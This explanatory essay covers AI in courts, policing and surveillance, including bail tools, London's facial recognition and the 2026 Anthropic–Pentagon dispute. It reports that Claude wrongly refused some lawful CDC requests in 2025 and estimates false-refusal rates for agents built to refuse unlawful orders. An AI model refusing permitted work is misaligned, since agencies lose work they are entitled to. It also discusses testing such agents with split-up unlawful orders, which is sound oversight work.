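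Ludwig and Mullainathan give examples of how arbitrary people can be. Louisiana judges give sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team loses in an upset. Immigration judges are 7 percent less likely to rule for an applicant when it is ten degrees hotter outside. An auditor can find and correct a fault in an algorithm much more easily than in a person. But Ludwig and Mullainathan do not want judges to follow algorithms mechanically, because a judge may know things that are missing from the data.

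Laws use vague phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which biased people have to interpret. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI is the first technology that can make such judgements "in a repeatable and mechanical way". He proposes using it to help judges, not replace them, and to monitor courts and police for rights violations. It could also help people get every benefit the law entitles them to. Amodei calls these ideas vague and possibly utopian, and warns that AI will probably improve surveillance and propaganda, which autocrats depend on.

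Some optimists expect AI to protect privacy as well. A guard who opens a bag to look for a bomb sees everything else in it, while a sniffer dog reveals only whether there is a bomb. Software could likewise check records, such as financial files, without any official reading them. Secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method, goes further by letting several organisations calculate a joint result without seeing each other's data, as long as at least one of them follows the procedure honestly. Estonian researchers have used it to look for tax fraud, but it has been too slow and costly for most purposes.

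Police leaders make the most confident current version of the claim. After the High Court upheld London's use of live facial recognition in 2026, Mark Rowley said the question was now "why we would choose not to" use it, according to the Metropolitan Police. He cited 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, and urged Parliament not to over-regulate. But police leaders are promising more arrests with few mistakes, which is different from promising that the state will coerce fewer people.

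### Fewer mistakes

The London figures suggest that better AI could reduce wrongful stops when police use it to match faces or number plates. Wrongful stops in London fell as the software improved, but false alerts have risen since its error rate levelled off. To keep mistakes down, stronger systems would have to keep improving faster than police expand their use.

That finding applies less well to predicting what people will do. Even the formula that Stevenson and Doleac built predicted reoffending poorly, and much of what leads someone to reoffend has not yet happened when a judge decides. But the Dane County tool used only a few facts about each person, while a current AI system could also read the police affidavit and a transcript of the hearing. The trial there is therefore weak evidence about what such a system could do. Repeating the trial with a model that reads the whole file would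 be a fair test.

Consistency does not make decisions lenient. If one judge jails 20 of every 100 defendants and another jails 40 of every 100 similar ones, a rule set at either rate would remove the difference between them. The immigration detention software became highly consistent when it began recommending detention for nearly everyone. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepts most of Sunstein's theory but argues that avoiding misuse also requires attention to empirical and technical problems.

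A flaw in a shared model also does wider damage than one judge's bias, because it affects every court that uses the model. The flaw may be easier to find and fix, as Ludwig and Mullainathan argue, but only if someone outside the agency can test the model.

### Investigation without investigators

The evidence on cheap surveillance probably applies best to capable AI. Even after tracking devices became cheap, police could follow only so many people because someone still had to go through the data. AI that reads the data removes much of that limit.

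Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He adds that each record may be harmless, but AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a very large scale.

Suppose an analyst needs 20 hours, at $50 an hour, to turn one person's records into a profile. A budget of $10 million pays for 10,000 profiles. If software makes each profile for $1, the same budget pays for 10 million. Suppose also that nearly everyone profiled is innocent, and that analysts wrongly mark 1 percent of people as suspicious while the software wrongly marks 0.1 percent. The number of people wrongly marked would still rise from about 100 to about 10,000.

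Robodebt shows how quickly this kind of growth can happen. Its growth is a better guide to capable AI than its errors are, because a capable system could avoid those errors by requesting and reading the payslips that Robodebt did not use.

Privacy-protecting software would not stop this growth and might speed it up. If a program checked every bank account and reported only probable tax evaders, officials would learn nothing about anyone else. US courts might then decide that the check, like a drug dog's sniff, is not a search. Innocent people would keep most of their privacy, while the government could pursue every small breach.

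### Reasons and appeals

AI could give everyone affected by a decision a patient explanation and a prompt appeal, which agencies rarely have the staff to provide. A system that answered Robodebt recipients' questions and checked their payslips could have cancelled many false debts within days.

A shortage of staff does not explain why Robodebt continued after tribunal members had cancelled some of its debts. An AI system that hears appeals one at a time could also correct single cases and leave a bad rule in place. The quick corrections might make the rule last longer, because fewer people would be angry enough to sue. An agency would need a duty to change the rule, or at least to publish the pattern, when many appeals succeed for the same reason.

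Explanations also need checking, because a language model can write a fluent reason for almost any decision, including one it reached on other grounds. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe an experiment in which people were as likely to let someone cut in line at a photocopier when the reason was empty ("because I need to make copies") as when it was real. An auditor could test a model's stated reason by changing the fact it cites, rerunning the case and seeing whether the decision changes. A system that answers questions truthfully would still be a clear improvement on the secret formulas that some defendants now face.

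### Officials who could refuse

Human officials can refuse an order, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Bail and sentencing judges have often declined to follow harsh recommendations, while ICE officers almost never did. Replacing judges with AI would therefore remove some protection against harsh decisions, though replacing ICE officers might remove very little.

Refusal to follow a rule can also hurt the people subject to a decision. In Kentucky, judges often set money bail even though the default is release without it. An AI system that followed the rules would have freed many more people there, but it would have detained nearly everyone at ICE. Such a system would give rules more force, so its effect on liberty would depend on who wrote them.

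Refusal matters most for orders that many people would find shocking. Large-scale repression has needed thousands of police officers, clerks and guards, any of whom might object or resign. Chinese police departments that bought more facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, so software had begun to replace some of these people before AI could do an investigator's job. Replacing such staff would also remove potential whistleblowers such as Edward Snowden.

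### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a 2026 dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic over who may limit such uses. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

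Anthropic said that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. Amodei wrote that some mass surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up. The company offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department objected to a private company having a veto. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said that control of the military belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*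 that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of essential military software creates uncertainty about operations.

Parnell and Amodei disagreed about what the law already forbids. Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance of Americans would not have ruled out anything the department could lawfully do if all such surveillance is illegal. But if the government may lawfully buy and combine people's records, "all lawful uses" includes much that many people would call mass surveillance.

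After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Courts have since ruled once for Anthropic and once against it, under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after the department installed it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation in September by two votes to one.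 Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion. The department had cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. The majority held that a supplier's ability to change how its product works can be a security risk even if its motives are good. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

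The restrictions would have been a weak limit on surveillance even if Anthropic had won both cases. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude, so it depended on the department to comply. The department has a reasonable point that voters can remove a government but not a company, though the public learned what the government was asking for only because a supplier objected.

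### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

Some legal scholars propose building AI agents that refuse to break the law, so that replacing officials with software does not remove everyone who might object. Such an agent could have stopped Robodebt, which had no basis in law, by checking the statute and refusing to calculate debts from a yearly average of income.

This kind of refusal should in theory satisfy a government that demands "all lawful uses". But the appeals court majority treated Anthropic's training of each new version of Claude as a way of changing what the product does, so a department might call a model trained to refuse certain orders a security risk. According to Bot Mutiny, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had not aimed the law at companies that are open about the limits they enforce.

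Agents would also wrongly refuse some lawful orders. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If one government order in 10,000 were unlawful, and an agent refused 90 percent of unlawful orders and 0.1 percent of lawful ones, only about 8 percent of its refusals would be correct. But it would refuse only about 11 of every 10,000 orders, few enough for a lawyer outside the chain of command to review each refusal.

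An agent may also miss an unlawful scheme if it sees only one small task, such as summarising a single person's travel records. It offers no protection when an order is lawful but the law is harsh. To test such agents, an inspector could send them fake unlawful orders, some split into harmless-looking parts, and publish how many they carried out.

### Limits on how far a tool can reach

Legislators can also limit reach directly, whatever the accuracy of the tool. The table shows evidence for and against five kinds of limit.

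| Limit | Evidence that it helps | Evidence that it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on use | New York could add speed-camera zones only when state legislators voted for them | Legislators raised the cap from 20 zones to 750 in six years |
| Limit on purpose | New York law bars other uses of speed-camera footage without a warrant or subpoena | Virginia forces disavowed immigration searches, but other agencies ran nearly 3,000 on the state's network |
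| Fixed threshold | A stricter threshold cut the share of British face searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent | Police chiefs reversed it the next month |
| Published counts | ICE's records let a judge compare detention before and after June 2017 | London's scans kept growing while police published the figures |
| Expiry date | A deadline in 2015 made Congress vote on the collection of phone records, which it then restricted | Congress renewed another surveillance power, Section 702, in 2012, 2018 and 2024 |

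Limits an agency sets for itself are the weakest, because the agency can drop them when they become inconvenient. Legal limits last longer, but the ICE settlement in New York shows that they also need enforcing.

The best evidence for caps comes from trials in child protection. A score led to more foster placements in Northampton, but it did not lead to more investigations in Colorado, where the number of investigations was roughly fixed. A cap on AI surveillance could limit how many people's records an agency may combine in a year, with a judge able to approve more in an emergency. The cap would sometimes block a justified investigation, but it would also make officials choose their strongest cases, as the cost of following people once did.

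Fixing a threshold in law is hard because a similarity score of 0.64 can mean something different in another company's software, or in the next version of the same software. A rule that set a maximum false positive rate and required a new test after each update would last longer, but it would still need to limit the number of checks.

### The cost of refusing accurate tools

Defenders of better tools reply that rejecting an algorithm leaves people to the judges whose sentences change with football results. The economist Timothy Taylor writes in *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (Conversable Economist, 2025) that he would prefer an algorithm if someone he loved faced a bail hearing before an unknown judge. Angelova and colleagues' results support preferring an algorithm to most judges.

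In 2019 New York City replaced its bail tool with one that Ludwig and Mullainathan helped to build. Under the old tool, 41 percent of white defendants but only 32 percent of Black ones got a recommendation of release, while under the new one about 84 percent of each group did. The city had set the new threshold to release as many people as it could without increasing missed court dates. Judges then released white defendants at a rate 3 percentage points higher than Black defendants, so the remaining gap came from the judges rather than the tool. Ludwig and Mullainathan also cite a randomised trial in which a predictive policing tool helped to reduce crime without increasing arrests.

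The reply works best for decisions that someone has to make anyway. A judge must release or jail each defendant, and a child protection agency must respond to each call. Sceptics who want to refuse a better tool for these decisions therefore need to show that people decide better without it. But even Taylor would have reason to ask about the threshold first, since the Dane County tool was harsher than the judge.

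The reply that refusing a tool leaves people to less accurate human checks is much weaker when the tool makes checks that officers would not otherwise make. Without the cameras in London, no officer would have checked most of the millions of people who walked past them. Refusing the cameras would still do harm, because some people wanted for serious crimes would stay free for longer, and some of them would hurt someone.
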